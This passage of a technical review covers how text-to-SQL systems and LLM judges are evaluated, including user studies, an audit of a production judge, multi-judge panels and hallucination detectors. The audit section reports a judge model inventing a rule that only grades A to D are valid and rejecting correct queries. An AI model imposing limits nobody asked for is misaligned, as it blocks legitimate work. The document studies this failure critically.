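Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested people in conditions closer to normal use. They gave 12 BIRD questions to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL product, based on GPT-4o, that displayed its SQL in an editable window. The other ten wrote their queries by hand. Both groups had hints that named the relevant columns.

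The product cut the time per question by 31 per cent, but its users got 46 per cent of the answers right, compared with 64 per cent for those who wrote SQL by hand. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08). The product also timed out repeatedly in one session, and excluding that session changes the figures to 50 and 64 per cent. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the product and 4.2 by hand.

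Of the 65 wrong answers from people using the product, 34 were silent errors with a plausible result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query with this condition:

```sql
WHERE author_name LIKE '%Adam%'
```

The percentage signs match any text, so the query also counted Douglas Adams and other authors with that surname, returning 39 instead of 21. All four users could read the condition before they ran the query, and the hint had used LIKE 'Adam' without the percentage signs. Users would probably have spotted the mistake faster from a list of the matching names than from either the SQL or the total.

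Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng analysed the spoken comments of 11 participants, four of whom used the product. Those four gave the right final answer in 13 of the 23 tasks (57 per cent) in which they said something positive and in 38 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65 and 67 per cent. Confusion was more informative. Participants using the product were right in 31 per cent of the tasks in which they sounded confused and 67 per cent of the others, though these figures come from only four people.

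A better display may help. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a study of SQLucid, a tool that links each part of the question to the matching SQL, explains the steps and lets users edit them. The study's 30 participants completed 85 per cent of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, 67 per cent with *DIY* and 56 per cent with MISP. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence at 6.4 with SQLucid, 5.3 with *DIY* and 3.8 with MISP. The contrast with the results of Ning and colleagues suggests that the design of the explanation and the difficulty of the errors matter more than whether there is an explanation.

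### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) tested this with 308 American adults, using factual questions instead of SQL. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some of the system's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

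| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

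Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

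People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation from Theta put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may be partly due to those particular questions.

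### What a user can settle by reading the query

These results suggest that a fluent description of a query is a weak safeguard on its own. If the model has misinterpreted the request, its description may repeat the error and still sound right. The rows behind an answer are closer to direct evidence, because users can compare them with what they already know. Neither Ning and colleagues nor Ipeirotis and Zheng tested whether people who don't know SQL can tell right queries from wrong ones when most are right, as they would be in an accurate system.

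Reading the query is most useful when the error is about what the request means. In the Jesenik example, a user could easily overlook the incorrect join between client numbers and account numbers, while a program can find it by comparing the query with the schema. But only the user knows whether "Jesenik" should refer to the client's district or to the branch that opened the account. If a system shows both readings and the clients each one includes, the user can choose between them without reading SQL.

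## A company's audit of its own text-to-SQL judge

Companies often put an LLM judge at the end of a text-to-SQL system without comparing its verdicts with people's. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes one such judge in a system for telecom data. On a set of difficult cases, the judge agreed with people barely more often than chance would predict.

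### The pipeline and the complaints

The system, SynCA, produces pairs of questions and SQL queries about a table of 604,146 telecom users. The rows are artificial, but the table keeps the quirks of the company's customer data, such as true and false stored as text. The company uses SynCA's output to test and train models, and about 30 people a day use an analysis tool that depends on that output.

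SynCA has four stages. GPT-5.4 writes a question, and three other models each write a query for it. If at least two of the queries return the same rows, the question-query pair passes. If not, the models debate for up to two rounds, with another model presiding. Finally, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judges each surviving query. Its prompt contains the question, the schema, the SQL and the first ten rows of the result. It grades the query as faithful (the SQL answers the question), faithful with a minor issue, or unfaithful.

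The audit began informally, when analysts reviewing the judge's rejections kept finding sensible queries rejected for unsound reasons. Two authors then labelled 234 pairs by hand, mostly ones the judge had rejected, and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

### Agreement on the hard cases

They found 192 correct queries and 42 wrong ones. The judge had rejected most of both:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
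|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 44 | 148 | 192 |
| Wrong according to people | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 50 | 184 | 234 |

The judge's false rejection rate was 77.1 per cent (148 of 192), and its false acceptance rate was 14.3 per cent (6 of 42). It agreed with people on the 44 correct queries it accepted and the 36 wrong ones it rejected:

$$p_o = \frac{44 + 36}{234} \approx 0.342$$

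People called 192 of the 234 queries correct and the judge accepted 50, while people called 42 wrong and the judge rejected 184, so the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = \frac{192}{234}\times\frac{50}{234} + \frac{42}{234}\times\frac{184}{234} \approx 0.316$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.342 - 0.316}{1 - 0.316} \approx 0.04$$

The analysts could therefore learn almost nothing from a rejection, since 20 per cent of the rejected queries were wrong, compared with 18 per cent of all queries in the set. Raw agreement alone would also have been a poor measure of the judge, because a program that accepted every query would have agreed with people 82 per cent of the time but had a kappa of 0.

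### Why another sample gave 0.42

The same judge reached a kappa of 0.42 on 200 further pairs. In both sets, 18 per cent of the queries were wrong, so a difference in the balance of categories can't explain the gap in kappa. Kappa can fall simply because nearly all the cases belong to one category, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for that reason.

The two kappas differ because the team drew the 234 pairs mainly from the judge's rejections, so that set has many correct queries that the judge had rejected and few that it had accepted. In the set of 200, 36 queries were wrong, so a kappa of 0.42 means the judge rejected at most about a third of the correct ones. The 0.04 measures the judge's performance on contested cases, and the 0.42 is closer to its everyday performance.

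Even the 0.42 is only a rough guide to everyday use. Liu and colleagues call the 200 pairs a uniform random sample. But Qwen3.6-27B, an open model they tested as a replacement judge, rejected exactly 40 of them (20 per cent), compared with only 10.4 per cent of the pairs outside the hard set. A random draw would almost never produce that gap, so the team probably selected a fixed number of pairs for each of Qwen's verdicts.

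### A rule that nobody had asked for

Many of the wrongful rejections involved a column of grades, which contains the codes A, B, C, D, E and z, as well as empty values. E stands for "other" and z for "not provided", and both are legitimate. For example, a correct query for the number of users with each grade returns rows for E and z, which appear in the judge's preview of the result. The judge tended to treat only A to D as valid and reject the query for including invalid grades, although the question had not asked to exclude any.

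Liu and colleagues call this "grade hallucination" and attribute 98 of the 148 wrongful rejections (66 per cent) to it. In other cases, the judge rejected queries for lacking a row limit or special treatment of empty values.

The 66 per cent is approximate because it comes from searching the judge's explanations for key phrases. A second coder found only 68 per cent of the same cases. That coder was GPT-4o-mini, the judge being audited, although the paper describes it as a different model from any under audit.

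### Changing the prompt

The team tried four other prompts with the same model on the 234 hard cases:

| Prompt | Kappa | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Definition of an unfaithful query | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| No preview of the result | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Reject only for a constraint stated in the question | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

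The original judge rejected most of the correct queries, while with each new prompt it accepted most of the wrong ones instead. Removing the preview worked best and reversed 93 of the 98 rejections over grades. That alone doesn't prove the preview caused the rejections, because the prompt in the last row kept the preview and also reversed 93.

Removing the preview from the judge's prompt raised kappa, but the share of accepted queries that were wrong stayed at 12 per cent. With the original prompt, the judge accepted 50 queries, of which 6 were wrong. Without the preview, it accepted about 204, of which about 25 were wrong. That included about 135 more correct queries than before, which matters to the analysts.

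### Stronger judges

Replacing the model helped much more. Liu and colleagues gave the original prompt to three newer models:

| Judge | Kappa, 234 hard cases | Kappa, 200 further cases | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

These judges still missed many errors in the hard set. According to the published scores, Opus rejected only 3 of the 192 correct queries but accepted 15 of the 42 wrong ones (36 per cent). GPT-5.4-mini also accepted 15 wrong queries, and Qwen accepted roughly 30 per cent of them.

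The study could not establish whether Qwen or Opus was better. The team took 382 pairs from outside the hard set and had people label the 96 on which the two models gave different grades. Qwen agreed with the human label on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The 95 per cent interval for the difference in kappa ran from 0.20 in Opus's favour to 0.28 in Qwen's. The team would have needed about 380 disagreements to detect a difference of 0.10 reliably.

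The company chose Qwen for routine work because of its price. The $0.10 figure is based on a cheaply rented graphics processor, but even at five times that rate Qwen would cost about a sixtieth as much as Opus.

### Combining judges

If one judge makes mistakes, adding another might seem a natural safeguard. The team combined GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini in two ways. The published scores are enough to reconstruct the counts:

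| Rule | Wrong queries rejected (of 42) | Correct queries rejected (of 192) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 27 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Reject if both judges reject | 24 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Reject if either judge rejects | 39 | 148 | 0.07 |

Requiring both judges to reject a query eliminated none of GPT-5.4-mini's nine false rejections, because GPT-4o-mini also rejected all nine, and it lost three justified rejections. Letting either judge reject a query caught 12 more wrong queries than GPT-5.4-mini alone but also rejected 139 more correct ones. The two judges disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right about 142 of them.

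Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking how often each judge is right when the two disagree before adding a second one. A lopsided split such as 142 to 12 means one judge is worse. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, split 12 to 7, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

For high-stakes work, the company now uses GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus together. Their verdict stands if all three agree, and otherwise a person decides. Kappa was 0.79, but only on the 89.7 per cent of cases where all three agreed. When a majority vote decided every case, kappa was 0.73, hardly better than Qwen alone, so most of the improvement came from leaving the other 10.3 per cent to people.

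A better prompt might do as well without human reviewers. When the team asked Qwen to reason step by step, its kappa on all 234 cases was also 0.79, as was Opus's. The margins of error are wide, and this was the best of several prompts tried on the same cases, so the gain may shrink on new ones. Still, the three-judge system costs $31 per 1,000 questions, plus the reviewers' time.

The published scores imply that the three judges were unanimously wrong on 10 of the 210 cases they decided. Since Opus rejected only three correct queries in the whole set, at least seven of those ten were incorrect queries that all three judges accepted. Human review would not have caught these errors, because people review only the cases where the judges disagree.

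Models share many of their mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human answers served as the reference. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

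$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ten judges that compared pairs of answers, and finds that they were worth about 3.5.

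In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed every possible panel of judges from six open models and accepted an SQL query only if all the members did. Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones, and panels with weaker models tended to do worse than others of the same size. Results also depended on which model had written the query, so a company that uses one text-to-SQL model should test its panel on that model's queries.

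### Errors that survived agreement among models

SynCA's earlier stages also rely on agreement, since nearly every pair in its output had at least two models returning the same rows. Many of those pairs are still wrong. Outside the hard set, Qwen rejected 10.4 per cent of the pairs. In the sample of 200, people confirmed 36 of its 40 rejections and found no errors among the 160 queries it accepted. This gives an estimate of

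$$0.104 \times \frac{36}{40} \approx 9.4\%$$

wrong pairs. Adding the 42 wrong queries from the hard set raises the share to about 11 per cent of the whole collection. Even that may be too low, because the estimate assumes that Qwen missed nothing outside the hard set, although it missed roughly 30 per cent of the wrong queries within it.

### The same judges on BIRD

The team then used all four judges to look for faulty gold queries among 106 BIRD questions about financial data. At least one judge flagged 65 of them. Two of the authors reviewed these and found errors in 27 gold queries (25.5 per cent of the 106). They attributed the other flags to ambiguous questions (16) and mistakes by the judges (22). One faulty gold query selects 20 August 1997 although the question specifies 2 September 1998, and another returns the youngest person instead of the oldest.

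| Judge | Share of the 27 errors found | Wrongful flags, share of 106 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o-mini made the fewest wrongful flags here, although it had rejected most of the correct queries in SynCA's hard set. GPT-5.4-mini became less reliable, often because it flagged queries when it had no proof that a value in them existed in the database. Fuller descriptions of BIRD's cryptic column names cut its wrongful flags to 11.3 per cent. On Spider, whose columns have plain English names, fuller descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's wrongful flags from 11.0 to 15.9 per cent.

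The first column of figures probably overstates how well the judges find errors, because nobody checked the 41 gold queries that no judge had flagged. Counting the ambiguous questions as well raises the share of faulty examples to 41 per cent, closer to the 49 per cent that Wretblad and colleagues found in financial questions.

Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026) ran a larger audit of this kind in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all 11,840 examples in the original Spider benchmark. Both models marked the same 1,132 gold queries as incorrect. The researchers checked a random sample of 212 of these against the database and confirmed 61 per cent as definite errors. Another 28 per cent had smaller faults, such as a missing DISTINCT, and only 3 per cent were clear false alarms.

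The judges also wrongly marked five questions about football players as unanswerable, because their prompt left out a file explaining that "HS" meant training hours. As with SynCA's grade codes, the errors came from misinterpreted labels.

### How far to trust the labels

The two authors who labelled SynCA's queries also tested the judges, so an outside annotator checked their work by labelling all 234 hard cases without seeing their labels or the models' verdicts. The annotator agreed with them on 224 cases (kappa 0.85), which indicates that their labels are not arbitrary. But with only 42 wrong queries, ten disputed labels are enough to change the error rates noticeably, and small differences between judges may not be reliable. On BIRD, an outside annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors, which lowers the share of faulty gold queries from 25.5 to 21.7 per cent.

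The audit is also limited because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions. The annotators could judge whether a query matched a question's wording, but there was no user to say what the question was meant to ask.

### Judges that receive the right answer

Some published judges agree with people far more often because they have an easier task. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system from the bank JPMorganChase and a GPT-4o judge that scored above 97 per cent on every measure of agreement with people. The judge matched people on 104 of 106 financial questions from BIRD and 127 of 129 football questions, which gives kappas of about 0.96 and 0.97.

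The judge's prompt contains the results of the gold query and the generated query, but not the question or the SQL. The judge therefore only has to decide whether the generated result contains the gold result, and it could not do this for a new request, which has no gold result. Because it accepts extra values, the answer "42, 99" counts as correct when the reference is 42. That is sensible if 99 is an additional column, but it means that the system's 78.1 per cent on BIRD was measured by a more lenient standard than ordinary execution accuracy.

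Such a judge also repeats any mistake in the reference. BIRD defines the total price of a purchase as amount times price, but several of its reference queries use only one of the two. After Bogdanov and colleagues corrected for this, their system's score on questions about payment cards rose from 65.6 to 71.9 per cent. But at least one generated query they present as correct is doubtful. It matches all of a customer's purchases to the same monthly record and then adds up the monthly figures, so it counts that record once for each purchase.

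*Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a reference query instead of a reference result. GPT-4 compares the generated query with the reference several times, and the team takes the majority answer. The team later revised the process for a newer model, rewriting nested queries as joins and asking the model to imagine running both queries on a small database. On artificial test pairs, the revised judge recognised 95 per cent of the equivalent pairs, up from 61 per cent, but only 84 per cent of the non-equivalent pairs, down from 90 per cent.

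### Judges in use without a reference

*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes how Amazon compared a judge with its data engineers on a system in use. The engineers strongly preferred the new system's query in 70 per cent of cases and the alternative in 10 per cent. The judge agreed with 83 per cent of these strong preferences, and the paper concludes that it is a reliable substitute for experts. But a judge that always chose the new system would have agreed in about 70 of every 80 of those cases, or 88 per cent. The 83 per cent agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell which queries the engineers would prefer.

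*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) proposes a judge called STEF that needs no reference, schema or database access. It receives the user's question, the text-to-SQL system's expanded version of the question, and the SQL. It lists the filters that the question requires and compares them with those in the query. A company can also list extra filters to allow, such as one that excludes deleted records. This should prevent some wrongful rejections, but only for conventions that the company has listed.

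STEF gives up to five points for the filters and up to five for the judge's overall verdict, converts the total to a percentage, and lowers it if the judge reports low confidence. The shop's COUNT(customer_id) query filters on the right dates, so it would earn all five filter points. Even if the judge confidently called it incorrect, the query would score 50 out of 100, which STEF rates "marginal" instead of "poor".

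Arif and Singh report average scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three text-to-SQL systems but not how often STEF agrees with people, so readers can't tell whether those systems are accurate or STEF is lenient. If the system misread the request, its expanded version of the question may also contain the mistake and make the wrong query look right.

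## Detecting claims that the retrieved text does not support

A written answer usually makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Many faithfulness checks therefore start by splitting the answer into claims. A model compares each claim with the retrieved text, and the score is the share that the text supports:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

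Researchers usually call a claim that the retrieved text does not support a hallucination. RAGAS, which Es and colleagues described in 2024, was an early tool for detecting such claims. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside FActScore, a method from 2023. Both split text into claims.

### One false claim in four

Suppose the shop's returns page now covers sale items. A customer asks whether they can return a jacket from the sale, and the system replies, "Yes, you can return it. Bring the receipt to the returns desk, which is open until 6 pm, and we will refund the card you paid with."

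| Claim in the answer | What the page says | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the sale jacket | Sale items are not returnable | No |
| The customer needs the receipt | Returns require a receipt | Yes |
| The desk is open until 6 pm | The desk closes at 6 pm | Yes |
| The refund goes to the card used for payment | Refunds go to the original card | Yes |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75, but the false claim is the only one the customer asked about. A reply that correctly refused the return and got only the closing time wrong could also score 0.75. Four more true claims about the returns desk would raise the first reply's score to 0.875 without making it any less misleading.

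The score also depends on how the checker divides the text. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence answer to when the Battle of Gettysburg took place. The second sentence gives the location, which the source supports, and a figure of over 50,000 casualties, which the source does not mention. Scoring by sentence gives 2/3, while splitting the second sentence into two claims gives 3/4.

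Many researchers use a stricter rule, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful. This rule catches the reply about the jacket. It also rejects the Gettysburg answer, even though the user asked only for the date and the date is correct. Neither method distinguishes the claim the user needs from the others.

### Splitting the answer or judging it whole

An LLM judge can check claims one at a time, as in RAGAS, or check the whole answer at once. An entailment classifier, a smaller model trained to decide whether a statement follows from a text, costs less to run. Tamber and colleagues compared these methods on four collections of summaries that people had checked for errors. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure.

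| Detector | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large (classifier) | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (classifier) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (classifier) | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (LLM judge) | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini (LLM judge) | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped some of the small classifiers, but the LLM judges did better with the whole summary. The comparison slightly favours whole summaries, because the table shows the better of two prompts for them, while separate claims had only one prompt. Still, GPT-4o did better with either whole-summary prompt than with separate claims.

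The main advantage of splitting an answer into claims is that it helps locate the error. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim-by-claim detector that marks the suspect part of an answer and quotes any conflicting evidence. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the detector scored an F1 of 0.776 for identifying unfaithful answers, compared with 0.727 when the same model read everything at once. For marking the right words, the detector scored 0.404, compared with 0.081 for the single reading.

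The paper's main result is an 83 per cent improvement in F1 over a commercial classifier that scored only 0.424. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini achieved most of that gain without splitting the answer.

### Building TRIVIA+

Testing a detector requires answers that people have already checked for errors. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a collection of 3,224 such answers. Its questions and source texts come from five older collections: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. They cover web searches, Wikipedia, medical documents and questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. The source texts average 9,300 characters, with a maximum of 94,000. In RAGTruth, an earlier benchmark, the source texts for questions average 1,300.

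Annotators checking random answers would have spent much of their time on correct ones. The team therefore had a large commercial model answer the questions and compared its answers with the reference answers using ROUGE, which measures shared wording. They kept the questions with an overlap below 0.1, then gave these questions and the same texts to two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

Low overlap does not prove an error, since a correct answer can use different words, and about 65 per cent of the collected answers were faithful. Because of the filter, the other 35 per cent is not an estimate of how often these models make mistakes. The filter also tends to miss answers that copy most of the reference but change one important detail. Chen and colleagues found that detectors did about equally well at two levels of overlap, but both were below 0.1, so the result doesn't show how detectors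 would handle such near-copies.

Using only the source text, annotators labeled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no claim about the question. One answer names Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the article gives only his surname and doesn't mention his job, so the correct label is "not mentioned". A plainly false claim counts as supported if it appears in the article.

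Labelling was difficult even for the 18 trained annotators. At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89 per cent of the time. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then dropped the least reliable annotators and used three people for each remaining answer. Agreement among three annotators, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.46, so some of the final labels are probably wrong or debatable.

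### Errors made to order

Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older collections. In HaluEval, the errors are artificial, because its makers told GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers. The errors in RAGTruth, Dolly and TRIVIA+ occurred naturally when models tried to answer correctly. The table gives F1 scores for four of the detectors:

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
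|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Comparison with repeated answers | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Trained detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |

The LLM in the first three rows is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third row, the detector generates three more answers and looks for inconsistencies with the original. The trained detector is a version of the open model Mistral 7B, which the team trained separately for each collection.

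Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, but none reached 0.7 on the natural errors. The trained detector probably got its near-perfect score on HaluEval by learning the style of the artificial answers. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity, the artificial errors were separate from the correct answers, while the natural errors were mixed in with them.

But F1 also falls when errors are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. Half of HaluEval's answers are unfaithful, compared with about 18 per cent of the RAGTruth answers used in this test. The published figures are enough to calculate the plain judge's error rates:

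| Collection | Unfaithful answers | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 13% | 24% |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 14% | 20% |
| Dolly | 43% | 35% | 27% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 18% | 29% |

The judge was about as accurate on RAGTruth as on HaluEval, so its drop in F1 from 0.825 to 0.617 comes from RAGTruth's lower share of unfaithful answers. It performed worse on Dolly and TRIVIA+. The trained detector declined much more, missing fewer than 1 per cent of the unfaithful answers in HaluEval but 30 per cent in RAGTruth and 23 per cent in TRIVIA+. Tests with artificial errors are therefore most misleading for detectors trained on the same kind of error.

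The plain judge had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+ without any training examples, even though the other two methods had an advantage. For the trained detector and the repeated-answer method, the team chose the cut-offs that scored best on the test answers. The judge's lead is small, and with 645 test answers it could be chance. In the original RAGTruth study, trained detectors beat LLM judges. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models and a more careful prompt.

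### Longer source texts

Detectors scored lower on TRIVIA+ when the source text was long. The plain judge's F1 was 0.09 lower on texts of over 5,000 characters than on texts of under 1,000. The drop was 0.22 for the trained detector and 0.23 for the comparison with repeated answers.

Part of this drop also comes from the share of unfaithful answers, which in TRIVIA+ is 40 per cent for short texts and 28 per cent for long ones. If a judge missed 18 per cent of unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 29 per cent of faithful ones at both lengths, this difference alone would lower its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. The plain judge's F1 drops by about as much, so this test does not show that the judge is worse at reading long texts.

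The same adjustment accounts for less than half of the trained detector's drop. Some of the rest may have occurred because the team had to leave the longest 16 per cent of examples out of the detector's training data. Another detector, ReDeEP, looks for signs of unsupported claims in a model's internal calculations. It ran out of memory on 14 to 22 per cent of the TRIVIA+ test answers, depending on the size of the model.

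### When the labels are wrong

Companies often train or test detectors on labels from another model because human labels are expensive. Chen and colleagues tried this with labels from an LLM judge, which matched the human labels 74.9 per cent of the time. The verdicts of a second judge, which was given three examples, had an F1 of 0.929 against the LLM's labels but 0.692 against the human labels. The two judges used nearly the same prompt, so they made many of the same mistakes, and the test against the LLM's labels counted those mistakes as correct.

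Wrong labels did less damage in training, where they lowered the trained detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of error. Flipping 15 per cent of the labels at random lowered F1 as much as systematic mistakes did, although Chen and colleagues single out systematic mistakes as the harmful kind in their introduction. The scores of the judges that had only a few examples in their prompts hardly changed.

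Human annotators can also miss many errors. Yu and colleagues report that when other annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu's team then relabelled all 2,675 of the benchmark's test answers and found 1.68 times as many unfaithful answers as the original annotators had. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary listed 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another summary changed the plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe".

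As with BIRD's faulty gold queries, some of the apparent false rejections of RAGTruth answers may therefore have been justified. But the new labels may favour Yu's detector, because an LLM chose which 1,546 answers to review and two of the detector's developers then decided what counted as an error.

### Answers from older models

All the answers in TRIVIA+ come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The commercial model gave unfaithful answers 18 per cent of the time, and the two open models more than 40 per cent. Current models probably make fewer errors, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. The judge in the study is also old, and a newer one might catch more, so the F1 scores don't measure how well today's detectors work on today's answers.

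A judge would also raise more false alarms for each correct warning if unfaithful answers were rarer. With the error rates measured on TRIVIA+, only 13 per cent of its warnings would be correct if 5 per cent of answers were unfaithful.

### Showing the judge other models' mistakes

An LLM can judge an answer more easily if it sees where people found errors in other answers based on the same source. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at the software company Vectara, takes these examples from FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles, each summarized by ten different models. To judge one summary, the LLM receives the article and the other nine summaries, along with the errors people marked in them and the relevant passages of the article.

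With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 per cent on FaithBench. The best earlier method scored 68.8 per cent, also with o3-mini, so the gain of 15 points comes from the human labels and the new prompt. FaithJudge still accepted 19 per cent of the unfaithful summaries and rejected 13 per cent of the faithful ones.

FaithBench is a particularly hard test because its makers chose articles on which earlier detectors often disagreed. The 84.0 per cent score also excludes summaries whose errors people considered harmless or debatable. When those were included and counted as unfaithful, the score was 77.6 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for an ordinary prompt. The gain was smaller still on RAGTruth's question-answering task, from 81.6 to 85.4 per cent.

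This method doesn't transfer directly to new documents because the examples have to concern the same source. An error that people marked in a summary of one article may show the judge which detail of that article models tend to get wrong, but it gives no information about other articles. To check an answer about a new document, a company would first have to collect several other answers about it and have people label them. That is practical for a benchmark, where researchers test each new model on the same articles. It might also suit a shop whose customers keep asking about one returns page, if someone updates the labels when the page changes.

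### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara also runs a public leaderboard that ranks LLMs by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims. In November 2025, after many models had bunched together at the top of the ranking, Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, including technical, legal and medical texts. Each model summarises the articles, and Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as unfaithful. Articles that a model declines to summarise do not affect its error rate, so Vectara separately reports how many it summarised.

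At the relaunch, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10 per cent. *hallucination-leaderboard*, a description of the project by the software agency DEV.co, lists the project's last update as 11 May 2026 and its classifier as HHEM-2.3, a closed commercial version. The articles are private to stop developers from training models on them, so outsiders cannot check the classifier's verdicts.

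The leaderboard's error rates are the rates at which HHEM flags summaries. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of faithful summaries, a model that made no mistakes would appear to have a 5 per cent error rate. HHEM can also miss errors. When Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial detector with the same 0.5 cut-off, it caught 61 per cent of the unfaithful answers in their relabelled version of RAGTruth, and only 27 per cent in the set of 408 answers. If HHEM missed similar shares of errors on the leaderboard, the reported rates would be too low.

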